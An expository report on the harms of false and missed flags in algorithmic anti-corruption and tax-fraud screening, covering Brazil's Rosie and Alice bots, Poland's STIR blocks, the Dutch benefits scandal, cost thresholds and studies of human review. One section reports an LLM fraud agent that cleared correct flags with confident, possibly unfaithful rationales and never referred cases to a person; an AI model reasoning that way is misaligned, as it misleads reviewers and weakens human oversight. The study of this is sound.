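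## What a false flag and a missed case cost

An agency that had measured its tool's errors would still have to decide how many wrong flags to accept in order to catch one more offender, and that depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The harm from a wrong flag depends mostly on what the agency does next. U4 gives no real example of the harms it expects from false flags. The closest examples come from Brazil, Poland and the Netherlands, and each differs in some way from a case where an anti-corruption model wrongly flags an honest official.

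### Legislators named by a bot

Odilla and Veloso (2024), in *Citizens and Their Bots That Sniff Corruption*, interviewed 27 people connected with Rosie and a similar Brazilian project, and found that public exposure was "Plan B" for both. Rosie's code of conduct ruled out publishing politicians' names until officials had dealt with the team's requests for clarification. In January 2017, volunteers spent five days checking the bot's findings by hand, then sent the lower house of Congress 587 requests questioning 971 reimbursements. The requests overloaded the understaffed department that handled the claims, and the team received only 62 answers.

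The team approached the federal audit court and the prosecution service and learned that officials would open a case only if the loss exceeded 10,000 reais, or 76,000 for some procedures. One of the founders then broke the code of conduct and set up an automated Twitter account. Rosie's posts named the politician and their state and linked to the suspicious claim. The World Bank's *Rosie the Robot* reports that the account had more than 40,000 followers. VICE's *Scientists Are Using Twitter to Battle Brazil’s Congressional Corruption* describes followers pointing out false positives after the bot had posted them.

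We don't know how much this harmed any honest legislator. The sums were usually small. The Internet Health Report quotes a director of the project as saying that the project had reported 219 representatives and questioned 378,000 reais in expenses. If both figures cover the same claims, that is an average of about 1,700 reais per representative. A false accusation over a few meals is embarrassing, but much less serious than one of bribery.

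Mistaken identity could do more damage. Odilla and Veloso report that both projects lacked the personal data to rule out namesakes when they traced links between politicians, donors, advisers and business owners. If a legislator's donor shares a name with a supplier, the legislator could appear to be sending public money to that donor.

The other project, Operação Política Supervisionada, reached a much larger audience when a Sunday night television programme broadcast its findings. The programme's staff contacted the politicians before naming them and included their explanations, so viewers heard the accusations and replies together, unlike Rosie's followers.

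### Careers, prosecution and political use

Rosie is a poor guide to what a false flag could do to a civil servant's career, because a ministry can suspend an employee during an inquiry, while a bot's post can't remove a legislator from office. An employee who is later cleared may get the lost salary back, but not the promotion that went to someone else in the meantime.

For prosecution, the closest comparison is the wrongful arrest in Detroit, where a false facial recognition match led directly to a man being detained. A false corruption flag might do the same if investigators skipped their own checks. The comparison is limited because the man was a private citizen, and because a detective can compare two photographs more easily than test a corruption score.

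Screening also harms people the tool never flags. China's Zero Trust programme cross-referenced 150 protected databases, including officials' bank statements, property transfers and private purchases, according to Köbis and colleagues. Honest officials whose purchases the software examined lost some privacy even if they received a low score.

A government could misuse the tool for political ends even if every flag were correct, by investigating the flags on its opponents and ignoring those on its allies. An audit that counted only false positives would find nothing wrong. Only an outside check of both dropped and pursued flags would detect the misuse.

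### Frozen business accounts in Poland

Poland's STIR system is a closer example of how a flag can harm a firm, although it is used to look for tax fraud rather than corruption. Banks send data on business accounts and daily transactions to a clearing house, which passes the data and a risk indicator to the tax administration. The administration combines these with other information, such as tax records, and can order a bank to block a firm's accounts for up to 72 hours. It can extend the block for up to three months if it has good reason to fear that the firm will not pay a tax liability of more than €10,000.

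A risk indicator alone rarely leads to a blocked account. The clearing house marked about 126,000 businesses as higher risk in 2024. The tax administration blocked the accounts of 258 firms that year, according to Ministerstwo Finansów's *Odpowiedź na interpelację w sprawie używania Systemu Teleinformatycznego Izby Rozliczeniowej (STIR)* (2025), the finance ministry's reply to a member of parliament. Ministerstwo Finansów's *Odpowiedź na interpelację w sprawie stosowania przepisów dotyczących blokady rachunków bankowych* (2026) reports what happened to the blocks imposed from 2022 to 2025.

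| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Blocks of up to 72 hours | 1,135 |
| Blocks extended for up to three months | 1,126 |
| Complaints to the tax administration | 364 |
| Decisions changed after a complaint | 14 |
| Cases brought before regional administrative courts | 177 |
| Rulings against the tax administration | 34 |

The yearly court figures in that reply add up to 27 defeats, but its text gives 34. The tables in Ministerstwo Finansów's *Odpowiedź na interpelację* (2026), sent two months later, also give 34.

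The ministry concludes that the great majority of blocks were justified. It counts only six, about 0.5%, in which a risk of tax fraud went unconfirmed, and says these exposed other risks, such as money laundering. But the courts ruled against the administration in about 19% of the cases that firms brought.

Neither figure is an error rate. The ministry was judging its own administration's work, and most blocked firms never complained. Some of them were presumably guilty, while others may have run out of money for a lawyer. The firms that sued probably had stronger cases than the rest, which would push the 19% up. A court can also overturn a block on a guilty firm. Since 2022, for example, judges have required evidence that the firm is currently using its bank for fraud, not just that it did so in the past.

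The short block is supposed to give officials time to decide whether a longer one is necessary, yet they extended all but nine of the 1,135 short blocks. In the first half of 2026 they extended all 156. Either the first analysis is very thorough, or the second decision adds little protection. A member of parliament asked how much of the decision rests on automated analysis and how much on an official's own assessment. The ministry replied by listing the legal provisions and the data that officials consider.

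In the six cases that the ministry acknowledges, the facts needed to assess the transactions properly emerged only during a later tax inspection. A firm can challenge an extension sooner. The administration must decide a complaint within seven days. If the firm then goes to court, the administration has another week to send the files, after which the court has 30 days to rule. A firm that does both may wait more than six weeks, not counting the time it needs to prepare its case.

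### After the account is frozen

A business that cannot use its bank account may miss payroll, tax and supplier payments in the same month. *Niewspółmierność środków zabezpieczających stosowanych przez organy władzy publicznej względem podatników* (2023), a commentary from a Polish tax institute, argues that officials sometimes block accounts without a detailed analysis, and that groundless blocks do irreversible harm to businesses. Its criticism covers account blocks in general, including those ordered by prosecutors, and is not limited to STIR.

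*Algorytm odcina dostęp do pieniędzy w sekundy*, an article on the local news site Warszawa w Pigułce, reports that banks often cancel a firm's loans after a block. It also warns that one payment from a dishonest customer can put an honest business under suspicion. Both claims are plausible, but the article names no firm that has experienced either.

There is better evidence that one suspicion can lead to a second penalty. Tax offices have struck companies off the VAT register because STIR had blocked their accounts. VATupdate's *Blocked bank accounts alone not grounds for automatic VAT deregistration, court rules* (2025) reports that a court rejected this reasoning and held that the authorities must prove a company took part in activities related to tax fraud, not just that it might have. Courts in Łódź and Poznań had ruled similarly, although neither decision was final at the time.

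A false flag could shut a firm out of public tenders. A supplier with frozen accounts may be unable to pay the deposit a tender requires, so it would miss out on the contract without any official deciding to exclude it. The buyer might never learn why a regular bidder had dropped out.

Winning in court does not necessarily save a business, so a favourable judgment should not be treated as a full remedy. Business Process Outsourcing International, a Warsaw firm, won 227 cases against the tax authorities and still came to what Money.pl's headline calls a sad end (*Wygrali ze skarbówką 227 spraw. Nie pomogło. Smutny finał*, 2026). A risk score may or may not have played a part in the dispute.

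In 2025 a member of parliament asked how the ministry planned to compensate firms for unjustified blocks. The ministry pointed to its record in court, denied that it was blocking honest taxpayers' accounts, and said it was not preparing to change the law on this point. Compensation would help wrongly blocked firms and affect how officials choose their targets, because an agency that pays nothing for its mistakes has little reason to track the losses they cause.

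### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The best-documented harm from risk scoring fell on parents who held no public office. The Dutch tax authority used an AI-driven tool to look for benefit fraud, and U4 reports that the tool treated dual nationality and low income as signs of high risk. The authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay their childcare benefits, often tens of thousands of euros. Many fell deep into debt. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

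The risk score was only part of the cause. Officials also reclaimed whole years of benefits over small mistakes in a family's paperwork. Under a milder recovery policy, the same wrong flag would have done far less harm, so nobody can judge the harm of a false flag from the software alone.

The Dutch case is only loosely comparable to corruption tools. A minister or a large supplier can hire a lawyer and speak to the press, so the case probably overstates how much a false flag would harm them. It is a better guide for a junior clerk or a family business with one public contract. They would have few savings to draw on in a dispute with the state, and the official reading their file might already assume they had cheated.

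### What a missed case costs

Nobody can measure the money lost in cases that never came to light, so the evidence comes from cases that tools have caught. In July 2025, the Dozorro team in Ukraine analysed 165 procurement procedures worth over 10 billion hryvnias and found violations in 89, most often inflated prices. According to U4, the team's work prevented 133 million hryvnias (about €2.7 million) of inefficient spending in the first half of that year. In Brazil, Alice, a bot that checks tenders and contracts, reduced financial losses in audited cases by 30%, according to a study U4 cites. Some of this waste of public money was probably due to incompetence rather than corruption.

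The loss from a missed case can be larger than the loss a flag could have prevented. Across the 1,135 STIR blocks from 2022 to 2025, the tax administration estimated lost tax at about 1.14 billion zlotys, or 1 million per block. The blocked accounts held only about 325 million, or 286,000 per block. A block may also stop a firm from committing further fraud, but in most cases it comes too late to secure all the lost tax.

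A missed case can encourage the offender. Suppose a procurement manager splits contracts among friends for three years while the software flags colleagues who handle larger sums. He learns which amounts the software doesn't flag, and his agency may leave him alone because his score is low. U4 warns that relying too much on MARA's rankings of Brazilian civil servants can create a false sense of security.

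A missed case also harms honest subordinates. A clerk who refuses to approve an inflated invoice may report her director and then be told that the system rates him as low risk. The score makes her complaint less believable, and she still has to work for him. Estimates of stolen money never include this harm, and it may persuade the next clerk to keep quiet.

Missing an obvious case can also discredit the tool. Köbis and colleagues suggest that if a government's algorithm overlooks blatant corruption, the public may suspect that those in power have tampered with it. U4 cites them in repeating the point, and neither source gives an example. The suspicion would be hard to disprove if the agency kept its model secret and had no record of who had changed it.

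Too many false flags can lead to missed cases. Alice emailed Brazilian auditors more risk alerts than their understaffed offices could handle, so potential red flags went unreviewed. An agency that lowers its threshold to avoid misses may therefore catch fewer offenders, unless it hires people to read the extra flags.

Software can also miss material that an accused person needs. In February 2025 the UK's Serious Fraud Office found that searches in its document software missed files because of formatting problems. Lawyers had already asked whether faults in the office's software had affected the evidence disclosed to defendants in earlier cases. According to U4, those doubts could undermine past convictions.

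### How sure an agency should be before it acts

The two costs can be combined into a rule. Let p be the probability that a flagged official is guilty, C_FP the cost of acting against an innocent person, and C_FN the cost of leaving a guilty one alone. If the agency acts, its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP, because acting is a mistake only if the official is innocent. If it does nothing, its expected cost is p × C_FN. Acting is the better choice when

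p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to

p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

If a false positive costs nine times as much as a missed case, the threshold is 9 ÷ 10, or 0.9. If it costs one nineteenth as much, as it might when the step is a discreet desk check, the threshold is 1 ÷ 20, or 0.05. The table uses invented costs to apply the rule to four steps an agency might take against the same official.

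| Step | Cost of a false positive ÷ cost of a missed case | Probability of guilt needed |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the declaration with a register | 1/19 | 5% |
| Ask the official about a discrepancy | 1/4 | 20% |
| Analyse all the official's assets | 1 | 50% |
| Suspend the official | 9 | 90% |

A risk score can differ from the probability of guilt. Suppose the deputy minister with the undeclared flat scores 0.91 on a model whose developers trained it on equal numbers of corrupt and honest officials. In that sample, 0.91 means odds of about 10 to 1 that he is corrupt. If only 1% of real officials are corrupt, the odds fall to about 1 to 10, a probability of 9%. His score justifies checking the property register, but not sending him a letter asking him to explain himself, and certainly not suspending him.

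The register check can change this. Suppose it finds an unexplained property for 80% of corrupt officials and 4% of honest ones. If it finds one for the deputy minister, the odds that he is corrupt rise twentyfold, to about 2 to 1, or a 67% probability. The agency can question him and analyse his assets, but it still cannot suspend him without further evidence, such as a payment from a contractor.

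The rule also explains why Brazilian officials turned away Rosie's small claims. An inquiry costs money even if the suspect is guilty. If that fixed cost is K, the threshold becomes

p > (C_FP + K) ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

When K is larger than C_FN, the threshold is above 1, so an inquiry is not worthwhile even if guilt is certain. Rosie's team complained that this informally permitted members of Congress to steal small amounts. The complaint was reasonable, because a member can make many small claims. The authorities could address this by adding up each member's suspicious claims over a year before comparing the total with the minimum.

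Under this rule, how sure officials should be before imposing a STIR block depends heavily on which costs they count. Suppose a wrongful block would destroy a business worth 2.6 million zlotys. If a correct block saves only the average 286,000 zlotys in the accounts, officials should be 90% sure before they impose one. If they count the full 1 million zlotys in estimated lost tax as the cost of a missed case, 72% is enough. For a wealthier firm that would lose only 30,000 zlotys in late fees and interest, the threshold is below 10% if a correct block saves 286,000 zlotys.

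These calculations compare acting now with never acting, but an agency can often check first and act later. If a clerk can settle the matter in an afternoon by calling the property registry, the agency has no reason to suspend anyone before the call, whatever the score. Waiting is harder to justify when the money could leave the country overnight. That risk is the best argument for a 72-hour block, but the argument is weaker for any longer block.

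### Rights that costs cannot override

Many lawyers and philosophers would object that an agency should not weigh an innocent person's rights against stolen money. They have good reason to worry, because the rule would justify almost any action if the loss from a missed case were large enough. If a corrupt minister could cost the country a billion euros and a wrongful suspension costs 10 million, the threshold is about 1%. An agency could then suspend a hundred ministers while expecting only one to be guilty.

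The usual reply is that every legal system accepts some risk of harming innocent people. Courts convict on proof beyond reasonable doubt, not certainty, and police could hardly investigate anyone if they had to be sure of guilt first. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that punishing an innocent person is ten times as bad as letting a guilty one escape, the threshold for punishment is a 10 ÷ 11 probability of guilt, or about 91%.

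This reply shows that legal systems tolerate error, but not that they may trade away any right for a large enough gain. It is more defensible for the agency to exclude any step that would infringe a right, and to use the rule only to choose among the rest. If the law requires evidence of a person's own acts and a chance to respond before a suspension, a 95% score does not replace either, however serious a missed case would be. Comparing two registers that staff may already consult infringes no right of this kind, so the agency can decide whether to do it by weighing the harm of a false flag against that of a missed case.

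## Whether explanations and human reviewers catch false flags

A false flag does far less harm if a reviewer rejects it before anyone acts on it. The invented agency that screens 100,000 officials starts with 900 correct flags and 4,950 false ones. Suppose its reviewers keep 95% of the correct flags and reject 80% of the false ones. They pass on 855 corrupt officials and 990 honest ones, which raises precision from 15% to about 46%. The review clears 3,960 honest officials and 45 corrupt ones, but those still flagged are slightly more likely to be honest than corrupt.

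These reviewers keep 95% of correct flags and 20% of false ones, so their review multiplies the odds that a flag is right by 0.95 ÷ 0.20, or 4.75. A reviewer who approves every flag, or rejects half of them at random, leaves the odds unchanged. Explanations therefore have to help reviewers tell false flags from correct ones, not just make reviewers stricter.

### How SHAP divides up a score

Feature attribution divides a model's score among the facts that went into it. SHAP, a widely used method, does this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among the players who produced it. Suppose a model puts a supplier's risk of corruption at 62%, and the agency flags every supplier above 50%. SHAP might break the score down as follows.

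| Fact | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Starting point: average for all suppliers | 4% |
| The supplier was the only bidder for its latest contract | +18 points |
| The buyer advertised that contract for an unusually short time | +11 points |
| The supplier shares an address with a firm that lost to it in an earlier tender | +32 points |
| Its contract history is clean | −3 points |
| Total | 62% |

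To get these numbers, SHAP adds the facts one at a time and records how much each one changes the prediction. The change can depend on the order. Suppose the model predicts 4% when it knows nothing about the supplier, 14% when it knows only about the single bid, 28% when it knows only about the shared address, and 54% when it knows both. The single bid then adds 10 points if it comes first and 26 if it comes second. SHAP takes the average:

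single bid: (10 + 26) ÷ 2 = +18

shared address: (24 + 40) ÷ 2 = +32

Four facts can be added in 24 different orders, and SHAP averages over all of them. In this example, the other two facts add the same amount in any order. For models made of decision trees, a version called TreeSHAP computes the averages without working through every order.

A counterfactual explanation instead describes a change that would have led to a different result. For this supplier, it might be: "Without the shared address, the score would have been 22%, and the system would not have flagged you." The score falls by 40 points and not by 32, because the address matters more when there is also a single bid. (This treats an unknown address as an unshared one, which is nearly right if few suppliers share an address.)

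A second bidder would also have cleared the supplier, by cutting the score to 36%. With a longer advertising period, the score would have been 51%, which is still above the threshold. The developer has to choose which of the two sufficient changes to display. The choice matters because the supplier can produce a lease to show that it has its own office, but it had no control over whether a rival bid.

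### What neither explanation can reveal

Suppose the address record is out of date because the losing bidder moved out two years before the tender. SHAP would still attribute 32 points to the address, and the counterfactual would still give a score of 22% without it. Neither method checks whether the model's data is correct. This problem differs from Rudin's objection that an explanation may misdescribe the model, because even a perfect description of the model would repeat the mistake in the record.

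The record could also be right and the shared address innocent. Small companies often register at their accountant's office, so two rivals with the same accountant would share an address even if they had never spoken. The system would give the same explanation for flagging two sham bidders run by one owner.

If two bidders are flagged for sharing an address, a reviewer could check whether the flag is false with a company register and a phone call. The register would show how many other firms use the address and who owns the two bidders. An explanation might speed up this check by pointing the reviewer to the address first, but a reviewer who reads only the explanation learns nothing new about the supplier.

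### Fraud analysts with real and fake explanations

The closest test of whether explanations improve review comes from online retail, where analysts decide whether to approve suspicious card payments. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues recruited three professional analysts who already knew a large merchant's review system. The merchant's model scores each payment from 0 to 1,000. The system generally approves payments below 500, declines those above 617, and leaves the rest to analysts. About 15% of the payments in the experiment were fraudulent.

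The analysts could approve a payment, decline it, or pass it to a senior colleague, who would usually do more research or contact the customer. They reviewed 500 real past payments with each of seven versions of the screen. One showed only the payment details, and another added the model's score. Three more added a list of the six features that had most influenced the score, according to SHAP or one of two similar methods, LIME and TreeInterpreter. The last two were placebos. One listed features picked at random, and the other listed irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of the payment.

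| On the screen | Average time | Frauds caught | Legitimate payments wrongly declined | Revenue lost through errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 79 seconds | 48.6% | 18.7% | 9.5% |
| Details and score | 51 seconds | 49.3% | 12.0% | 8.9% |
| With SHAP | 67 seconds | 38.4% | 10.6% | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 66 seconds | 40.5% | 12.1% | 10.0% |
| With LIME | 58 seconds | 38.7% | 8.0% | 11.6% |
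| With random features | 56 seconds | 38.7% | 10.0% | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant features | 62 seconds | 29.9% | 9.5% | 9.7% |

The times include ten extra minutes for each payment that an analyst passed to a senior colleague. The last column gives the share of possible revenue the merchant would lose through wrong decisions. A missed fraud counts as a larger loss than a wrongly declined sale.

The score made the analysts faster and more accurate. The explanations slowed them down, with no statistically significant improvement on any measure of correctness, and real explanations did no better than the placebos. Analysts declined fewer legitimate payments with either LIME or random features than with the score alone, but they also caught fewer frauds. They seem to have become more inclined to approve payments in general, rather than better at recognizing false alarms.

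However, the explanations made the analysts more confident. They said they were sure of their decision 24% of the time with the score alone, 27% with SHAP and 36% with LIME. They also rated the quality of the information more highly. An agency that only asked its reviewers whether explanations helped could therefore get a misleading answer.

The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. Each version of the screen covered only about 75 frauds, so a gap of ten percentage points in the share caught could be due to chance. All three analysts also saw the versions in the same order, with SHAP first among the explanations and the placebos last, and may have learned to ignore the lists.

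The same analysts had taken part in an earlier experiment in which half of the payments were fraudulent. Explanations appeared to restore much of the accuracy that analysts lost when they saw only the score. This apparent benefit disappeared when Amarasinghe and colleagues used the real share of fraud, larger samples and a third option for doubtful payments. They suggest that analysts who expect little fraud may judge badly when half the payments are fraudulent. A developer who tests explanations on equal numbers of corrupt and honest officials could likewise report a benefit that an agency would not get in practice.

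The analysts' results also suggest that the invented reviewers are unrealistically good at keeping correct flags. When they saw only the score, the analysts kept 49% of the correct flags and 12% of the false ones. At those rates, the invented agency would pass on 444 corrupt officials and 594 honest ones. Precision would be 43%, almost the same as before, but the review would wrongly drop 456 corrupt officials instead of 45. Payments with middling scores are the hardest to judge, so reviewers might do better with a full range of flags.

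Analysts who saw the score also passed fewer payments to a senior colleague: 2.2%, compared with 5.9% when they saw only the payment details. They felt sure of their decisions twice as often, yet caught hardly any more of the fraud. Passing a payment on is the step that brings in evidence from outside the system. If a score saves an anti-corruption agency time by discouraging this step, the time saved may not be worth the lost evidence.

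The fraud experiment tested only feature attribution. In *When Bias Backfires*, Kuhl and Bush (2025) gave participants biased AI recommendations in simulated hiring decisions, with or without counterfactual explanations. They conclude that counterfactuals influence how far people adopt the system's bias. This finding is relevant to a tool that over-flags one agency's staff, but it does not show that a counterfactual helps a reviewer recognise an individual false flag.

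### Rationales written by AI agents

Some newer systems write a short argument for each verdict instead of listing features. The argument may be easier for an investigator to follow, and it can include evidence that the scoring model never used. It may also sound convincing when it is wrong.

Sharma tested such an agent on 60 simulated payments, half of them fraudulent, that were hard for a conventional model to classify. The agent, built on the language model Llama 3.3 70B, could look up the payment details, the conventional model's score with its main SHAP values, the connections between accounts, and similar past cases. It then had to give a verdict and a written rationale.

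The agent was right in 39 cases, while treating any score of at least 0.5 as fraud gave the right answer in 43. The two methods disagreed on eight payments, which the agent cleared although each scored at least 0.5. Six of them were fraudulent, so the agent had rejected six correct flags and two false ones. It wrote a coherent rationale each time. It could have referred doubtful cases to a person but never did.

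One of the six was a transfer to an account that had received money from nine different senders. The model gave it a 68% probability of fraud. In its rationale, the agent called this score "the strongest piece of evidence", but it cleared the payment because it looked more like a legitimate past case than a fraudulent one.

A rationale is faithful if it gives the reasons that produced the verdict. The stored transcripts show which evidence the agent retrieved, but not which evidence determined the verdict. In this case, the agent ruled against what it had called its strongest evidence. Sharma compared all eight disagreements and found that the agent had repeatedly relied too much on similarity to past cases. That pattern is better evidence of how the agent reached its verdicts than any single rationale.

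Testing whether a rationale is faithful requires changing the evidence. A researcher could alter the similarity figures, leave everything else alone and run the agent again. If the verdict changed, the figures affected it. The researcher could do the same with facts the rationale leaves out, such as the surname of a supplier's owner. If a new surname changed the verdict while the rationale still discussed only the shared address, a reviewer who relied on the rationale would be checking the wrong thing. Sharma did not run this test.

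Sharma describes the rationales as a source of misplaced confidence, but no human reviewers took part, so the study cannot show that anyone would have believed them. Llama 3.3 is also well behind the models available in late 2026, so a newer agent might be right more often. An agency would still need to compare the agent's verdicts with the known outcomes, because how well a rationale was written did not indicate whether the verdict was correct.

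Public auditors are already using written justifications. *ALICE 360 V2* (2025), a presentation by Brazil's federal audit court (TCU), describes an eight-organisation pilot that compares prices across public purchases. One language-model agent sorts the items into categories, another looks for price differences between similar items, and a third reviews the categories every week. The system justifies each decision about which items belong together. An auditor who sees that it has matched a basic ambulance with one equipped for intensive care can dismiss the price alert immediately.

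This explanation is more useful than a risk score with SHAP values because the auditor can compare the two purchases directly. TCU reports that auditors now complete four investigations in the three hours that one used to take, and that inspectors have confirmed overpricing in the field. It also reports a "success rate" of 70–75% but doesn't define success. The presentation gives the same range for the software that reads scanned documents, so the figure can't be treated as the share of alerts that are correct.

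TCU lists the agents' checks on one another among its safeguards. These checks could catch careless mistakes, but agents working from the same incomplete purchase records can all make the same mistake. A person must approve changes to the categories, but that approval would not necessarily catch a bad comparison within a category.

### How people respond to a machine's advice

Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice too much, leads reviewers to keep false flags. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to ignore a machine's advice even when it is right, leads them to dismiss correct ones. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measured both among 1,592 members of the American public and cadets at the West Point military academy. The public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups ignored correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

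The cadets' training and experience may have protected them from automation bias, but did not seem to make them more likely to accept correct advice. These rates depend on the task and may differ for auditors. But an agency that trains its reviewers only to distrust the tool should be prepared to lose correct flags, as the fraud analysts did. Green similarly concludes from earlier experiments that people usually override an algorithm's advice at the wrong times.

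Reviewers may also accept the flags that match their expectations and doubt the rest. Ugale (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, argues that fraud examiners can rely too much on risk scores and favour familiar patterns of fraud. An examiner who has spent years on sham suppliers might readily accept a flag on a new firm registered at a private house, but dismiss one on a builder that has worked for the city for decades. Ugale sees these habits as predictable under pressure, and wants agencies piloting a tool to study how examiners use it as well as whether the underlying model is accurate.

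Even an unprejudiced reviewer can miss a bias that is visible only across many files. The invented tool that learned from one agency's active inspectors flagged that agency's honest staff far more often than another agency's. Each flagged person's file might contain a warning or an audit finding that made the flag look reasonable, so only someone who compared the two agencies would notice the bias.

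Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied whether professionals correct for discriminatory AI in lending and hiring decisions. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) reports on their experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, along with interviews and workshops. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) presents the study as a reason to go beyond human checks alone. For a corruption tool, that would mean also counting flags and errors by agency, region and party, which no reviewer can do from a single file.

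### Alice and the auditors' time

All these experiments assume that somebody looks at each case. Auditors in Brazil could not always review every alert from Alice, the bot that checks tenders. It emails them about signs of trouble, such as an inflated estimate or a requirement that shuts out competitors, so they can intervene before the government awards the contract.

In *Estudo sobre a eficácia e a eficiência do uso da ferramenta Alice*, Dantas and Martins, two auditors at the comptroller general's office, examined how useful 17 alerts from 2021 were. The alerts concerned tenders at three state-owned technology and telecommunications companies. Staff had classed 13 of them, or 76%, as false, including alerts about lift maintenance and light bulbs. One official usually handles each alert and can take up to seven working days, so the false ones could have taken up to 91 working days.

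The alerts were still worth having. Changes to three tenders saved an estimated 18.4 million reais, enough to pay an auditor for decades. A single tender for a data centre accounted for 16.5 million of that. The main downside was the time auditors spent on the alerts, since an alert about a draft tender does not accuse a named person of anything. A tool that flagged 17 officials and was wrong about 13 of them would be much harder to defend.

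The sample was small and not random, one tender appears in it twice, and one of the four alerts classed as correct was still under analysis. The 76% figure also reflects the auditors' own judgment. Nobody seems to have investigated the 13 tenders further to check whether the staff were right to dismiss the alerts.

Alice sent 1,276 alerts across the whole comptroller general's office in 2020, which led to 77 audits. If every alert had taken the full seven days, checking them all would have taken about 40 people a year. According to OECD OPSI's *Robot Alice bid contract and notice analyser*, the bot analysed 190,923 purchases in 2023, and its alerts led to 203 audits. Neither set of figures separates the alerts that an auditor examined and dismissed from those that nobody opened. An agency that counts both as "reviewed" would overstate its protection against errors.

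Some auditors may not have used the tools at all. Neves, da Silva and de Carvalho (2019) surveyed 60 auditors across Brazil and found low use of Alice and three similar systems at the federal audit court. At banks, false alerts take up about 27% of the working hours of teams that fight financial crime, according to an industry estimate cited by Sharma.

The invented agency illustrates how a shortage of time affects review. Suppose it has three reviewers who each work 1,600 hours a year, and that a proper check takes two hours. They can check 2,400 of the 5,850 flags properly, or rush and spend about 49 minutes on each. Suppose that rushed reviewers still keep 95% of the correct flags but reject only 30% of the false ones.

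| Approach | Corrupt officials passed on | Honest officials passed on | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rush through all 5,850 flags | 855 | 3,465 | 20% |
| Check a random 2,400 properly | 351 | 406 | 46% |

Rushing finds more than twice as many corrupt officials but exposes more than eight times as many honest ones. Rushing might be acceptable if the next step is another discreet check of the records, but not if it is a formal inquiry. The agency could improve on a random selection by checking the flags with the highest scores first. It should take no action on any flags it leaves unchecked.

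An agency can also match the number of alerts to the number of reviewers. ALICE 360 lets each organisation set a minimum value for the purchases it analyses. TCU suggests a high minimum, such as 1 million reais, for smaller audit teams and a low one, such as 10,000 reais, for teams that can investigate more alerts. However, an official could evade a high minimum by splitting a large contract into small ones.

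The better remedy is to fix the cause of the false alerts. Dantas and Martins note that state-owned companies follow a different procurement law from ordinary agencies, and recommend adapting Alice's checks to that law. Adjusting a check once to fit the law could save auditors from rejecting the same kind of false alert every week.

### What reviewers need besides time

A reviewer needs access to records that the model did not use. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the score did little to help the analysts catch fraud because the model picked up signals the analysts would have noticed anyway. Someone who sees only the supplier's score, its SHAP values and the database entries behind them cannot discover that one of those entries is wrong. The reviewer checking the shared address needs the lease and the ownership register, and permission to call the landlord or the firm. The agency should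 have stronger grounds than a flag before it seeks more intrusive records, such as bank statements.

The reviewer also needs authority to close a case. If keeping a flag takes one click but dismissing it requires a written report and a manager's signature, a busy reviewer may keep flags that she believes are false. Suppose reviewers dismiss only half of the flags they believe are false. The invented agency would then pass on 2,970 honest officials instead of 990, and precision would fall from 46% to about 23%. Requiring a short reason for either decision would avoid this imbalance.

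Reviewers use their authority better when they expect to answer for their decisions. *Computer Says No* (2021), a paper on organisational responsibility, reports that people who feel accountable examine decisions more thoroughly and use more information, which reduces automation bias. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), which concerns decisions made with erroneous scores, also cites evidence that social accountability reduces automation bias, while time pressure may increase reliance on a system. But if managers blame reviewers for every missed case and never for a false accusation, reviewers are safest keeping every flag.

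A second review is worthwhile when it is independent of the first. Suppose the agency gives the 855 correct and 990 false flags that survived the first review to a second group of equally good reviewers. If the second group's errors are independent of the first group's, it upholds the flags on 812 corrupt officials and 198 honest ones, and precision rises from 46% to 80%. If the second group reads the first group's notes and agrees with everything, precision stays at 46%. Real reviewers will fall between these two cases, because the same record can mislead both groups.

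An agency could make reviewers more independent of the model by hiding its score, but in the fraud experiment, analysts who saw only the payment details were slower and wrongly declined more payments. As a compromise, reviewers could record an initial opinion before seeing the score. The agency could then measure how often they changed their minds after seeing it and, once the outcomes were known, whether those changes were for the better. Reviewers also need to be independent of the people they are checking, which the agency can arrange by sending flags on one office to reviewers in another.

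Finally, reviewers need to learn how their cases turned out. In ordinary casework, a reviewer who keeps a false flag may learn of the mistake when an investigation clears the official, but one who dismisses a correct flag never finds out, because the file closes. Reviewers who learn only from their false alarms are likely to dismiss more and more flags, including correct ones. Sending a random sample of dismissed flags to investigators would let reviewers learn from wrong dismissals too.

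ALICE 360's developers are replacing informal comments with a structured form on which auditors rate the quality of the analysis. The form could help identify alerts that auditors find confusing or useless. But the fraud analysts gave high ratings to explanations that did not measurably improve their decisions, so ratings alone won't show whether auditors are catching more errors. That requires comparing the auditors' decisions with known outcomes.

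### A trial that would settle the question

An anti-corruption agency could test explanations on its own flags. The trial would use professional reviewers and keep the real mix of correct and false flags, since an artificial mix may have skewed the results of the earlier study of card payments. It would also measure the effect of explanations separately from that of better access to records.

| What the reviewer sees | Without outside records | With outside records |
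|---|---|---|
| Score only | Condition 1 | Condition 2 |
| Score and a real explanation | Condition 3 | Condition 4 |
| Score and a placebo explanation | Condition 5 | Condition 6 |

A random draw would decide which flags each reviewer sees in each condition, and in what order, so that practice would not favour one condition. The placebo explanations would list plausible facts about the target that had little influence on the score. If reviewers did equally well with real and placebo explanations, any improvement over seeing the score alone would come from slowing down or feeling observed, not from the explanation's content.

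The trial would have to be large. By the usual statistical standards (80% power at the 5% significance level), the agency would need about 900 false flags in each condition to detect a rise from 80% to 85% in the share that reviewers reject. It would also need to check whether explanations cause reviewers to reject correct flags. Detecting a fall from 95% to 90% in the share of correct flags they keep would take about 430 correct flags per condition. Only 15% of the invented agency's flags are correct, so each condition would need about 2,800 flags in total. Comparing just two conditions would use nearly all of its 5,850 flags, so a trial of all six would need several agencies or several years.

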